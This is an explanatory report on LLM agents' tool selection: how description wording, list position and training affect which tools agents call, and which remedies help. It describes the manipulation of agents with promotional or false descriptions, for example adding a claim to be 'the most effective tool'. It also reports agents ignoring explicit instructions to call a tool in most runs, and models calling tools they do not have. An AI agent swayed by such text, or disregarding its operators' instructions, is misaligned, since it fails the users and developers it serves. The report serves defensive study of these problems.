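The experiment used test cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that have one request and one suitable tool, and added to each a second tool with the same interface but an edited description. Each case ran twice, once with the edited tool listed first and once with the original first. Each tool's score was the share of cases in which the model called it with correct arguments and made no incorrect call to it.

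The swap was necessary because models favour certain positions. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. If the edited copy had always come first, an edit with no effect would have seemed to give it nearly six times the original's usage. Averaged over both orders, each identical copy gets 46.9%, which is the fair baseline for judging an edit.

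Faghih and colleagues then added one sentence to one copy, claiming that it was the most effective tool:

| Descriptions | One copy | The other copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 80.2% (listed first) | 13.6% (listed second) |
| One with the added sentence, both orders | 78.3% (edited) | 10.5% (original) |

Agents used the edited copy over seven times as often as the original, mostly because the original's usage fell sharply. The edited copy's usage rose by only about two-thirds from the 46.9% baseline.

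The share of requests that GPT-4.1 answered correctly barely changed, at about 79%, as expected, since the added sentence contains nothing that helps with parameter filling. (The shares for the two copies add up to more than 79% because a model can call both in one reply.) A provider who added the sentence would gain a lot of traffic without benefiting users.

### Examples, length and claims of maintenance

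Faghih and colleagues also tried claims of active maintenance, usage examples, longer and shorter text, brand names, numbers, a different tone and other languages. None of these affected GPT-4.1's choices as much as the assertive sentence, though maintenance claims had a strong effect. When several edits were combined, both GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B used the edited copy more than ten times as often as the original.

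*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, published in November 2025, compares 17 models, up from ten in the study's first version. The assertive sentence and the combined edit were the most effective overall. Faghih and colleagues add on their conference poster that maintenance claims worked especially well on proprietary models, and that larger models and reasoning models were also vulnerable.

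Some of these edits are more suspect than others. If a tool really is maintained, an agent has a good reason to prefer it, and a usage example may help the agent write a valid call. But the model can't check whether the tool is maintained, and a higher selection rate doesn't show whether the example led to more valid calls.

### Praise and position in newer models

Haochuan Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, reused the assertive sentence with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, which had to call exactly one of two tools. The sentence raised the edited tool's share by 49.1 percentage points for nano and 38.3 for mini, out of a possible rise of about 50. A real difference in ability had less effect on nano. A tool that stated the capability the task needed gained 42.7 points over a rival that stated a worse one. For mini, that gain was 50 points, which was larger than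 the gain from the assertive sentence.

The main experiment used ordinary advertising, such as "The ideal weather forecast tool", and padded the descriptions to about the same length. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share by 44 points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable fact, such as a forecast's grid resolution, raised it by 28 points for nano and 40 for mini, about as much as a single superlative. On three other types of task, held back until the analysis was fixed, the four kinds of praise together still added more than 30 points.

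With identical descriptions, both models favored the tool listed first by about 72 points. In an earlier, exploratory round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead chose the second of two neutral descriptions 79% of the time. So a provider can't rely on being listed first, and a test that uses only one order can overstate or understate a description's effect. Claude was the least responsive of five models to sales text, but still chose the sales-heavy description in about 68% of trials.

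Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied real tools instead of copies. They assembled ten groups of five APIs that do the same job, with 100 requests per group, and ran each request five times so that every API came first once. They measured bias as the distance from an even split among *K* tools:

`bias = 1/2 × sum over all tools of |tool's share − 1/K|`

With five tools, an even split scores 0 and always choosing the same tool scores 0.8. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37, so 25% to 37% of their calls would have to go to other APIs to make the split even. The same formula applied to list positions gave scores from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Position tended to matter most when no API stood out.

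Promotional wording had little consistent influence in this study, and the best predictor of an API's share of selections was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. I'd expect both this result and the seemingly contradictory results of the other two studies if promotional wording mainly breaks ties.

The experiments added strong praise to otherwise identical text, while the 50 real descriptions differed in many ways at once. Even so, the measured features explained less than 40% of the variation in the APIs' shares.

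Some of the remainder may come from training, which rewriting a description can't change. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on text full of one API's metadata, and that API's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

### Defects in 10,831 servers

The audit of 856 tools graded descriptions without looking at the code. For their much larger collection, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare descriptions with the code behind them, and sorted the problems into 18 kinds under four headings. They then measured how each heading affects selection:

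| Heading | Most common defects (cases) | Selected when poor → good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing account of what the tool does (3,572) | 6.2% → 17.8% |
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137) | 7.1% → 15.9% |
| Completeness | No account of return values (3,093), no parameter description (1,285) | 8.4% → 14.3% |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467) | 9.1% → 10.6% |

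Comparing the descriptions with the code reveals errors that a reader of the descriptions alone would miss. In 572 cases the description included behaviour that the code lacked, and in 931 cases it omitted something the code did. These counts depend on GPT-4o mini's judgement. A repeated name such as `read_file` is a problem only when an agent has two tools with that name.

For the last column, Wang and colleagues took ten servers and wrote good and deliberately poor versions of their descriptions, changing one heading at a time. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers and gave GPT-4o mini 100 requests per server, ranging from "Read file" to requests with a full path and a reason. The effects of 11.6% for functionality and 8.8% for accuracy are differences in percentage points. A good description of what a tool does nearly tripled its selection rate.

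Functionality brought the largest gain for the shortest requests, at 14.2 points, while accuracy brought the largest for the most detailed ones, at 10.0 points. The gain from completeness rose from 3.6 points for the shortest requests to 8.3 for the most detailed.

The accuracy result is odd because the model never saw the code, so nothing in its input showed which description was true. It must have responded to some other quality of the accurate text, perhaps that it was more specific. If so, a specific but false description might have worked just as well.

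### Five servers that do the same job

Wang and colleagues also formed ten groups of five equivalent real servers, in areas such as finance and calendars, and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. The rate ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

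The 20% baseline is theoretical, since nobody measured how often the model chose those ten servers before the rewrite, and Blankenstein and colleagues found that models rarely split their choices evenly. Wang and colleagues don't mention rotating the order of the servers, so position may account for part of the result. They did keep the rewritten text close to its original length.

An advantage of this size would also shrink if the other four providers rewrote their descriptions. Haochuan Wang models praise as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each provider gains by adding it whatever the others do, but if all add it, their shares return to their original levels. Unlike praise, clearer descriptions can still help the agent after every provider has adopted them.

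### Being chosen and being right

The contest measured which server the model selected and not whether it completed the task. Among equivalent tools, a biased choice costs the user little. The harm comes when the promoted tool is worse, which *Advertising to Agents* tested by praising tools whose stated limits were too low for the request. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4 nano chose the inadequate tool:

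| Request | Praised tool's limit | Rival's limit | Without praise → with praise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% → 80% |
| A search for 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% → 68% |
| A meeting with 40 attendees | 5 attendees | 100 attendees | 5% → 35% |
| An email to 120 recipients | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% → 20% |

GPT-5.4 mini was more robust but still chose the inadequate search tool in 43% of trials where the tool's description praised it. Neither model ever chose a tool whose stated region or language ruled it out, such as a US-only forecast when the user asked about Nairobi. The file example was probably hard because the limits were in different units, so a description should give limits in the units users are likely to mention.

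A rewrite can therefore raise a tool's usage and make the agent worse. Suppose an agent has the `get_weather` tool and a separate forecast tool. A developer tests it on 100 requests, of which 40 concern present conditions, 40 concern forecasts and 20 need no tool. With invented numbers, an assertive sentence in the description of `get_weather` might have this effect:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
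| Calls to `get_weather` | 36 | 70 |
| Correct choices among them | 32 | 39 |
| Precision | 89% | 56% |
| Recall | 80% | 98% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

A developer who tested only the 40 requests about current conditions would see recall rise from 80% to 98% and publish the new description. They would miss the errors in the other 60 requests, where the agent now calls `get_weather` when users ask for a forecast or the meaning of "overcast".

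The test set should include requests that belong to a neighbouring tool and requests that need no tool. The agent should choose between the tool and its real competitors, listed in more than one order. A developer who publishes a server for strangers' agents can't know every competitor, but can include a few popular servers that do similar work. If the tools are equivalent, either choice is correct, so it is more useful to measure whether the agent completes more tasks.

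The same applies to automatic rewriting. A system that scored descriptions by how often the agent called the tool would eventually write "the most effective tool", because that phrase gets the tool called more often. Microsoft's procedure has some protection against this, since it also shows the rewriting model the requests that were wrongly routed to a skill.

### Choosing tools by how they behave

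Faghih and colleagues say the problem arises because nothing ties a description to the tool's actual behaviour. They propose basing selection on records of past use, either the agent's own or a community's, but didn't build or test such a system. A client could, for instance, record how often each weather tool returned a usable forecast and give the model that figure beside the description.

Models seem to respond to ratings. In the exploratory round of *Advertising to Agents*, a three-star "commercial partner" rating lowered the share of the sales-heavy tool by 13 to 42 points, depending on the model, though the word "commercial" may have contributed. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners had a detectable effect only on Claude, lowering the tool's share by 12 points.

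If the record counts calls, a tool that attracted agents with praise will look good for that reason alone. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents recommended titles, not tools, and some of them saw how many recommendations each title already had. With the counts visible, every model's choices differed significantly from those it made independently and became less predictable. Success rates on a fixed set of test calls would not depend on agents' earlier choices, and would give a new tool a record before any agent had used it.

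Blankenstein and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which a small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can handle the request and software picks one of them at random. Over 99% of the tools the model listed were suitable, and it found 89% of the suitable ones. The method removes most of the bias among equivalent tools, but a slow or unreliable tool gets as many calls as a good one. The model also still relies on the provider's text, so a tool could get onto the list through a false claim about what it can do.

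Haochuan Wang recommends that the registries where agents find tools put each tool's limits in structured fields, hide sales text from the agent and randomise the order of the tools. When nano saw only structured fields, it chose the adequate tool in 88% of trials, compared with 49% when it saw the limits in ordinary prose alongside praise. Prose without praise reached 84%, so deleting the praise gives most of the benefit. A registry would also have to verify the fields, which the study didn't test. Agent developers needn't wait for registries, since a client that can replace descriptions before they reach the model can also remove praise and shuffle the list.

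## Fine-tuning an agent compared with rewriting its tools

Rewriting tool descriptions changes only the text given to the model. Fine-tuning leaves that text as it is and trains the model further on example tool calls, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning usually costs more than editing text, and only someone who can train the model can do it.

### The same 991 tools used in two ways

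Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They had already trained one copy of it to write descriptions, which became Trace-Free+. They fine-tuned another copy to act as an agent, using the same 991 training tools. Then they tested the fine-tuned agent and the unmodified one, each with the original descriptions and with the ones Trace-Free+ wrote. The table shows the share of queries solved, with the gain relative to the first row:

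| Agent | Descriptions | StableToolBench | RestBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | Original | 37.4% | 54.1% |
| Unmodified | Rewritten | 40.1% (+7.2%) | 62.1% (+14.8%) |
| Fine-tuned | Original | 40.0% (+7.0%) | 55.0% (+1.7%) |
| Fine-tuned | Rewritten | 41.8% (+11.8%) | 62.9% (+16.3%) |

Guo and colleagues report relative gains of 10.7% for both rewriting and fine-tuning on StableToolBench, and 1.0% for fine-tuning on RestBench. These differ from the gains above, which are calculated from their own success rates.

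The results don't support the paper's claim that better descriptions are a "force multiplier" for fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned agent didn't gain more from them than the unmodified one. It gained less on StableToolBench (1.8 points instead of 2.7) and about the same on RestBench (7.9 instead of 8.0). The two remedies seem to fix some of the same failures on StableToolBench, while on RestBench their gains add up.

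The table has no error ranges. RestBench has 157 queries, so the 0.9-point gain from fine-tuning there is one or two queries, while the 8-point gain from rewriting is about 13. In the first row, the unmodified 4-billion-parameter model solved 54.1% of RestBench with the original descriptions, but GPT-4.1 averaged only about 44% on the same queries in the main test. Guo and colleagues don't comment on this difference. The scoring may have differed between the two tests, so comparing rows within this table is safer than comparing them with other results.

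### Why the training transferred poorly

StableToolBench's tools come from the same marketplace as the training tools, so the fine-tuned agent had already been trained on similar names, formats and schemas. RestBench's film and Spotify tools look different, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent had adapted to the distribution of its training tools and couldn't generalise to RestBench's.

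For example, a film query may need a `person_id` from a particular search tool, and a description can name that tool. Fine-tuning on weather and sports APIs might teach an agent to look for IDs in earlier results, but it can't teach the agent which film tool returns a `person_id`.

But Trace-Free+ also learned from those 991 tools, so training on them can transfer. Guo and colleagues argue that good tool definitions repeat a few patterns, such as a statement of scope or a list of valid values, which a model can learn to write and then apply to any tool, whereas an agent might cope with bad definitions in practically unlimited ways.

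I think that argument is plausible but too general for the evidence. The experiment used one small model and one training set built from 2,189 requests. A larger and more varied set might have produced an agent that transferred better. RestBench also gives the agent many more tools to choose from, so there is more confusion for clearer descriptions to remove. That could explain why rewriting helped more there, but not why fine-tuning helped less.

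The choice depends on who controls the agent and the tools, as well as on accuracy. The publisher of an MCP server can't fine-tune other people's agents, but a better description reaches all of them. A company that runs one agent on a fixed set of internal tools can fine-tune that agent, and transfer matters less to it. It still has to repeat the fine-tuning when it moves to a new base model, whereas it can keep the descriptions and retest them.

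### A better model or better descriptions

Many developers can't train their model but can switch to another. Guo and colleagues' results on version 2 of the Berkeley leaderboard allow a rough comparison:

| Tasks and descriptions | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live, original | 79.28 | 52.40 | 84.98 |
| Live, rewritten | 80.63 | 53.45 | 86.41 |
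| Non-Live, original | 88.56 | 63.11 | 91.24 |
| Non-Live, rewritten | 89.04 | 65.50 | 91.55 |

New descriptions raised the score slightly in all six comparisons. On the Live tasks, which people wrote, they raised GPT-4.1's score by 1.35 points, or about 30 of 2,251 tasks. Switching to Gemini 3 Pro with the old descriptions would have added 5.7 points, about four times as much, and doing both would have added 7.1.

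Rewriting descriptions can help only a little on this benchmark because the agent rarely faces a hard choice. The Live tasks offer about three tools each and the Non-Live tasks about one and a half. On multi-step StableToolBench queries, the same kind of rewriting raised GPT-4.1's score by 11 points. A developer whose agent makes single calls from a short list of tools should probably try a better model first. For multi-step tasks with long lists, it makes sense to test new descriptions before paying for a more expensive model.

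The stronger model didn't benefit less. New descriptions removed about 10% of Gemini's remaining errors on the Live tasks and about 7% of GPT-4.1's.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 25 to 33 points below the other two models, and Guo and colleagues give no reason. The leaderboard uses separate code to parse each model's replies, so a format mismatch could lower a score. The model may also have answered with questions, as Anthropic's models often did in Skripko's test. Nobody has tested either explanation here, and the scores are poor evidence of how well the model uses tools.

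### Advice for newer models

Those three models are old, and developers now recommend shorter prompts for their successors. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. In a sample of the company's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut total tokens by 41% to 66%. These figures are for system prompts, so they don't show the effect of shortening tool descriptions alone.

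Anthropic's Claude Code team had a similar experience. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, July 2026), Thariq Shihipar and Cat Wu explained why they had cut the product's system prompt by 80% for the newest models. They said that examples had limited the models to what was shown, and that blanket rules caused trouble in cases they didn't fit. For instance, an instruction to always verify front-end changes makes little sense when a user wants one word replaced. Older models still get the full prompt.

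Yet in April 2026, Anthropic's documentation still asked for "extremely detailed descriptions" of tools. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a description can contain both facts and coaching. A more capable model needs less coaching on how to approach a task, but it still needs facts it can't work out, for example that a stock-price tool leaves out the last day of a date range. Developers who shorten a description for a newer model should keep such facts and try removing the examples and general advice.

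Descriptions of a tool's output have become more important because GPT-5.6 can write a program that calls several tools and processes their results before the model sees them. OpenAI advises that descriptions document the returned fields, their types and the tool's behaviour on errors. Guo and colleagues considered output descriptions less important for choosing tools and filling parameters, since they mainly help an agent interpret a response. Trace-Free+ includes them for only 27% of the tools the researchers examined. An agent that has to write code to process a response before it arrives would need them far more often.

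Contradictions may also do more harm than they used to. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but is more sensitive to its context, and unclear or conflicting guidance can make it stop work early. The warning is about skills and instruction files, but a tool description that contradicts the system prompt could plausibly have the same effect. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has no specific advice on tool descriptions.

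All this advice comes from vendors, and it doesn't measure how much the newest models gain from a rewrite, but it does suggest how to find out. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommended starting with the smallest prompt that works and then tuning the tool descriptions on representative examples. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. Sentences added to a description because an older model kept making a mistake must become outdated in the same way. A developer who changes models should rerun the tests with those sentences removed.

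### Calling, asking and abstaining

Some failures come from a model's habits, and rewriting tool descriptions has less effect on these. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested whether a model calls a tool, asks the user for missing information, says that it can't answer, or makes up an answer. Every request needed a tool, so making up an answer was always wrong.

Most of the difficult cases started as requests that a tool could handle. Removing one required value from a request produced a case where the tested model should ask a follow-up question. For cases where it should say that it can't answer, a language model wrote a related request that the tool couldn't handle, such as a request for a student's grades when the tool returns other student records. In 258 of the 3,652 test cases, the tested model had no tools.

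Existing models did badly, and size didn't reliably help. Qwen 2.5 chose the right behaviour in 48.9% of cases with 3 billion parameters and 49.2% with 72 billion. Many models picked a tool call even when they had no tools, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 57% of the time. Tool descriptions couldn't have prevented this because there were no tools to describe, but an instruction in the system prompt might have helped.

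Ross and colleagues attribute the habit to training data with many examples of calls and few of abstaining. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways:

| Training | Right behaviour | Calls a tool when it has none | Correct calls, Berkeley Live | Correct abstentions, Berkeley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing tool-calling data | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| The same, plus correct When2Call answers | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
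| Existing data, then preference training | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Preference training uses pairs of right and wrong replies to make a model more likely to give the right one. When Ross and colleagues trained the model only on right answers, it became more cautious but also made fewer correct calls. To avoid this in preference training, they devoted half of the data to calls, pairing each correct call with a damaged version. This preserved the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy, though a 4-billion-parameter model still lost 3.9 points.

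The same procedure produced the When2Call training and test cases, so part of the gain in the first column could come from familiarity with their style. The last column is a better check because its cases come from a different benchmark, and the improvement there is even larger. Training took three to four hours on 64 GPUs, which is modest for a company that trains models but far more than the few minutes it takes to rewrite a description.

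Reinforcement learning is another way to change the habit. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on When2Call from 69.4% to 80.8%. Most of the gain came from rewarding correct decisions about whether to use a tool. Accuracy reached only 72.5% without that part of the reward, but 79.0% without the part for a correct final answer.

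Before this training, the newer Qwen model already matched the 69.1% scored by the 4-billion-parameter model that Ross and colleagues had trained specially for the task. If both studies scored their models in the same way, general improvements in training had already fixed part of the problem.

Prompts give only crude control over whether a model calls a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested this on 2,700 tasks, some of which a model could solve without a tool. At comparable accuracy, the best prompting method cut tool calls by only 4.2%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a task needed a tool from the model's internal state before it wrote anything. Depending on the prediction, software began the model's reply with a sentence that steered it towards or away from a call. This cut calls by 38%, with a 1.7% loss in accuracy. The information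 was evidently present in the model but had too little effect on its behaviour. The method requires access to the model's internal state, which commercial APIs don't normally provide.

Training can also change which part of a definition a model relies on. A model that picks `get_weather` because of its name may ignore a description that says the tool covers only one country. Hammer, a family of small models from 2024, was trained with function masking, which replaces the names of functions and parameters in the training data with random strings so that the model has to use the descriptions to make the right call. If an agent ignores a clear description, a developer who can't retrain the model can try giving the tool a more accurate name.

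### A tool that agents skipped

An agent may also fail to use a tool despite clear instructions to use it. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) gave Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tool called CodeCompass. The tool lists the files that import a given file, inherit from it or create objects defined in it. The agent had to modify a Python web application with about 40 source files.

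The system prompt told the agent to call this tool before editing anything. The tool's own description also included "Use this before editing any file". Even so, the agent never called it in 51 of 88 runs (58%). Whether it did depended heavily on the task:

| How the agent could find the required files | Runs that used the tool | Files found without access to the tool | Files found with access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
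| Keyword search | 6 of 27 | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| A chain of imports from a named file | 0 of 30 | 79.7% | 76.4% |
| Code structure only, with no shared vocabulary | 31 of 31 | 76.2% | 99.4% |

In one task of the last kind, the agent had to add a logger to the `BaseRepository` class. The change also affects `database.py`, which has no obvious connection to the wording of the request, but a single call to CodeCompass lists that file.

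Paipuru reports that the agent found 99.5% of the required files in runs that used CodeCompass and 80.2% in runs that didn't. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because 31 of the 37 runs that used the tool were on one kind of task. The last row is better evidence because it compares the same tasks with and without access to the tool. But it still counts only whether the agent opened the right files, not whether its changes worked.

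The tool might have helped with import chains, but the agent made no calls to it, so there is no way to tell. Paipuru suggests that the agent skips the tool when its usual search seems good enough. That explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment didn't test it.

The position of the instruction may matter. On the tasks in the last row, 30 of 35 early runs used the tool. Paipuru then moved the instruction into a mandatory checklist at the end of the prompt, and all 31 later runs used the tool. Only five early runs didn't use it, so chance could account for much of the difference, and the paper reports this change only for tasks where the agent already used the tool most of the time.

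Paipuru mainly recommends forcing the first call, but several of Anthropic's newest models don't allow forced calls. If an agent should make a call every time, there is little reason to leave the call to the model. The agent's developer can get the same result with ordinary code that runs the tool on the file named in the task and adds the output to the context before the model starts. The experiment included a version of this in a third set of runs, where software put a ranked list of search results into the prompt, so the agent didn't have to decide whether to search.

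### Absolute file paths

The remaining option is to change the tool. When Anthropic built a coding agent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the model made mistakes with relative file paths, which start from the current directory. An agent in `/repo` can open `tests/test_api.py`, but after it moves to `/repo/src`, the same path refers to `/repo/src/tests/test_api.py`, which may not exist. An absolute path such as `/repo/tests/test_api.py` refers to the same file wherever the agent is.

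Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, and *Building effective agents* reports that the model then used it "flawlessly". If the description had only warned the model to keep track of its directory, the model would still have had to do so correctly, possibly for a hundred steps. Anthropic doesn't say how many errors the model made before the change or how much the change contributed to the agent's benchmark score.

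As another safeguard, the same agent's editing tool replaces the text the model specifies only if that text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, Anthropic explains, the model gets an error message and can try again instead of silently editing the wrong place.

Anthropic's engineers redesigned the tools and also tested how the model might misunderstand them, then edited the descriptions to prevent it. They spent more time on the tools than on the main prompt. A redesign can also remove tools. The team told Willison that by July 2026 Claude Code had dropped its separate search tools and used ordinary shell commands for searching, which gave the model fewer tools to choose between.

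However, only a tool's owner can change it, and a change may break existing programs that depend on the old interface. An agent developer can often avoid both problems by writing a wrapper, a small program that calls the original tool, as in the stock-price example.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The first step is to find out from execution traces which kind of failure is common, because some remedies take far more resources than others. The evidence for the remedies is also uneven. Controlled comparisons support the rows on descriptions and training. The advice to run a skipped tool from code is an inference from CodeCompass, and the row on changing state rests mainly on Anthropic's account.

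| Failure | Remedy the evidence favours | Cost | Who can apply it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent confuses two tools with different purposes | Rewrite the description to state the boundary | Minutes per tool, plus labelled requests for testing | Tool developer, or agent developer through the client |
| Two tools have overlapping scopes | Merge them or redraw their scopes | Engineering time and new tests | Owner of both tools |
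| The agent lacks a fact about a value, such as a required full title | Add the fact to the description | Minutes, if someone knows the fact | Tool developer, or agent developer through the client |
| A call has an unknown field or a value of the wrong type | Strict mode with an accurate schema | A short delay for each new schema | Agent developer |
| A call breaks a rule that links parameters | Redesign the parameters so the bad combination can't occur | A code change or a wrapper | Tool owner, or agent developer with a wrapper |
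| A correct value depends on changing state, such as the current directory | Require a value that doesn't depend on it | A code change or a wrapper | Tool owner, or agent developer with a wrapper |
| The agent invents a value the user never gave | Supply the value from code, or describe where to get it and when to ask | Low, unless the tool must change | Agent developer or tool developer |
| The agent calls a tool when none fits | A model trained to ask and abstain | A change of model, or a training run (about 200 to 250 GPU-hours in When2Call) | Agent developer for a switch, model developer for training |
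| The agent skips a tool that every task needs | Run the tool from code before the model starts | A small code change, plus the tokens in the result | Agent developer |
| The agent has too many irrelevant tools | Shortlist tools, or load them on demand with a feature such as OpenAI's tool search | Setup, and the risk of leaving out a needed tool | Agent developer |
| The agent chooses good tools but plans badly | Switch to a stronger model | Often a higher price per token, plus retesting | Agent developer |
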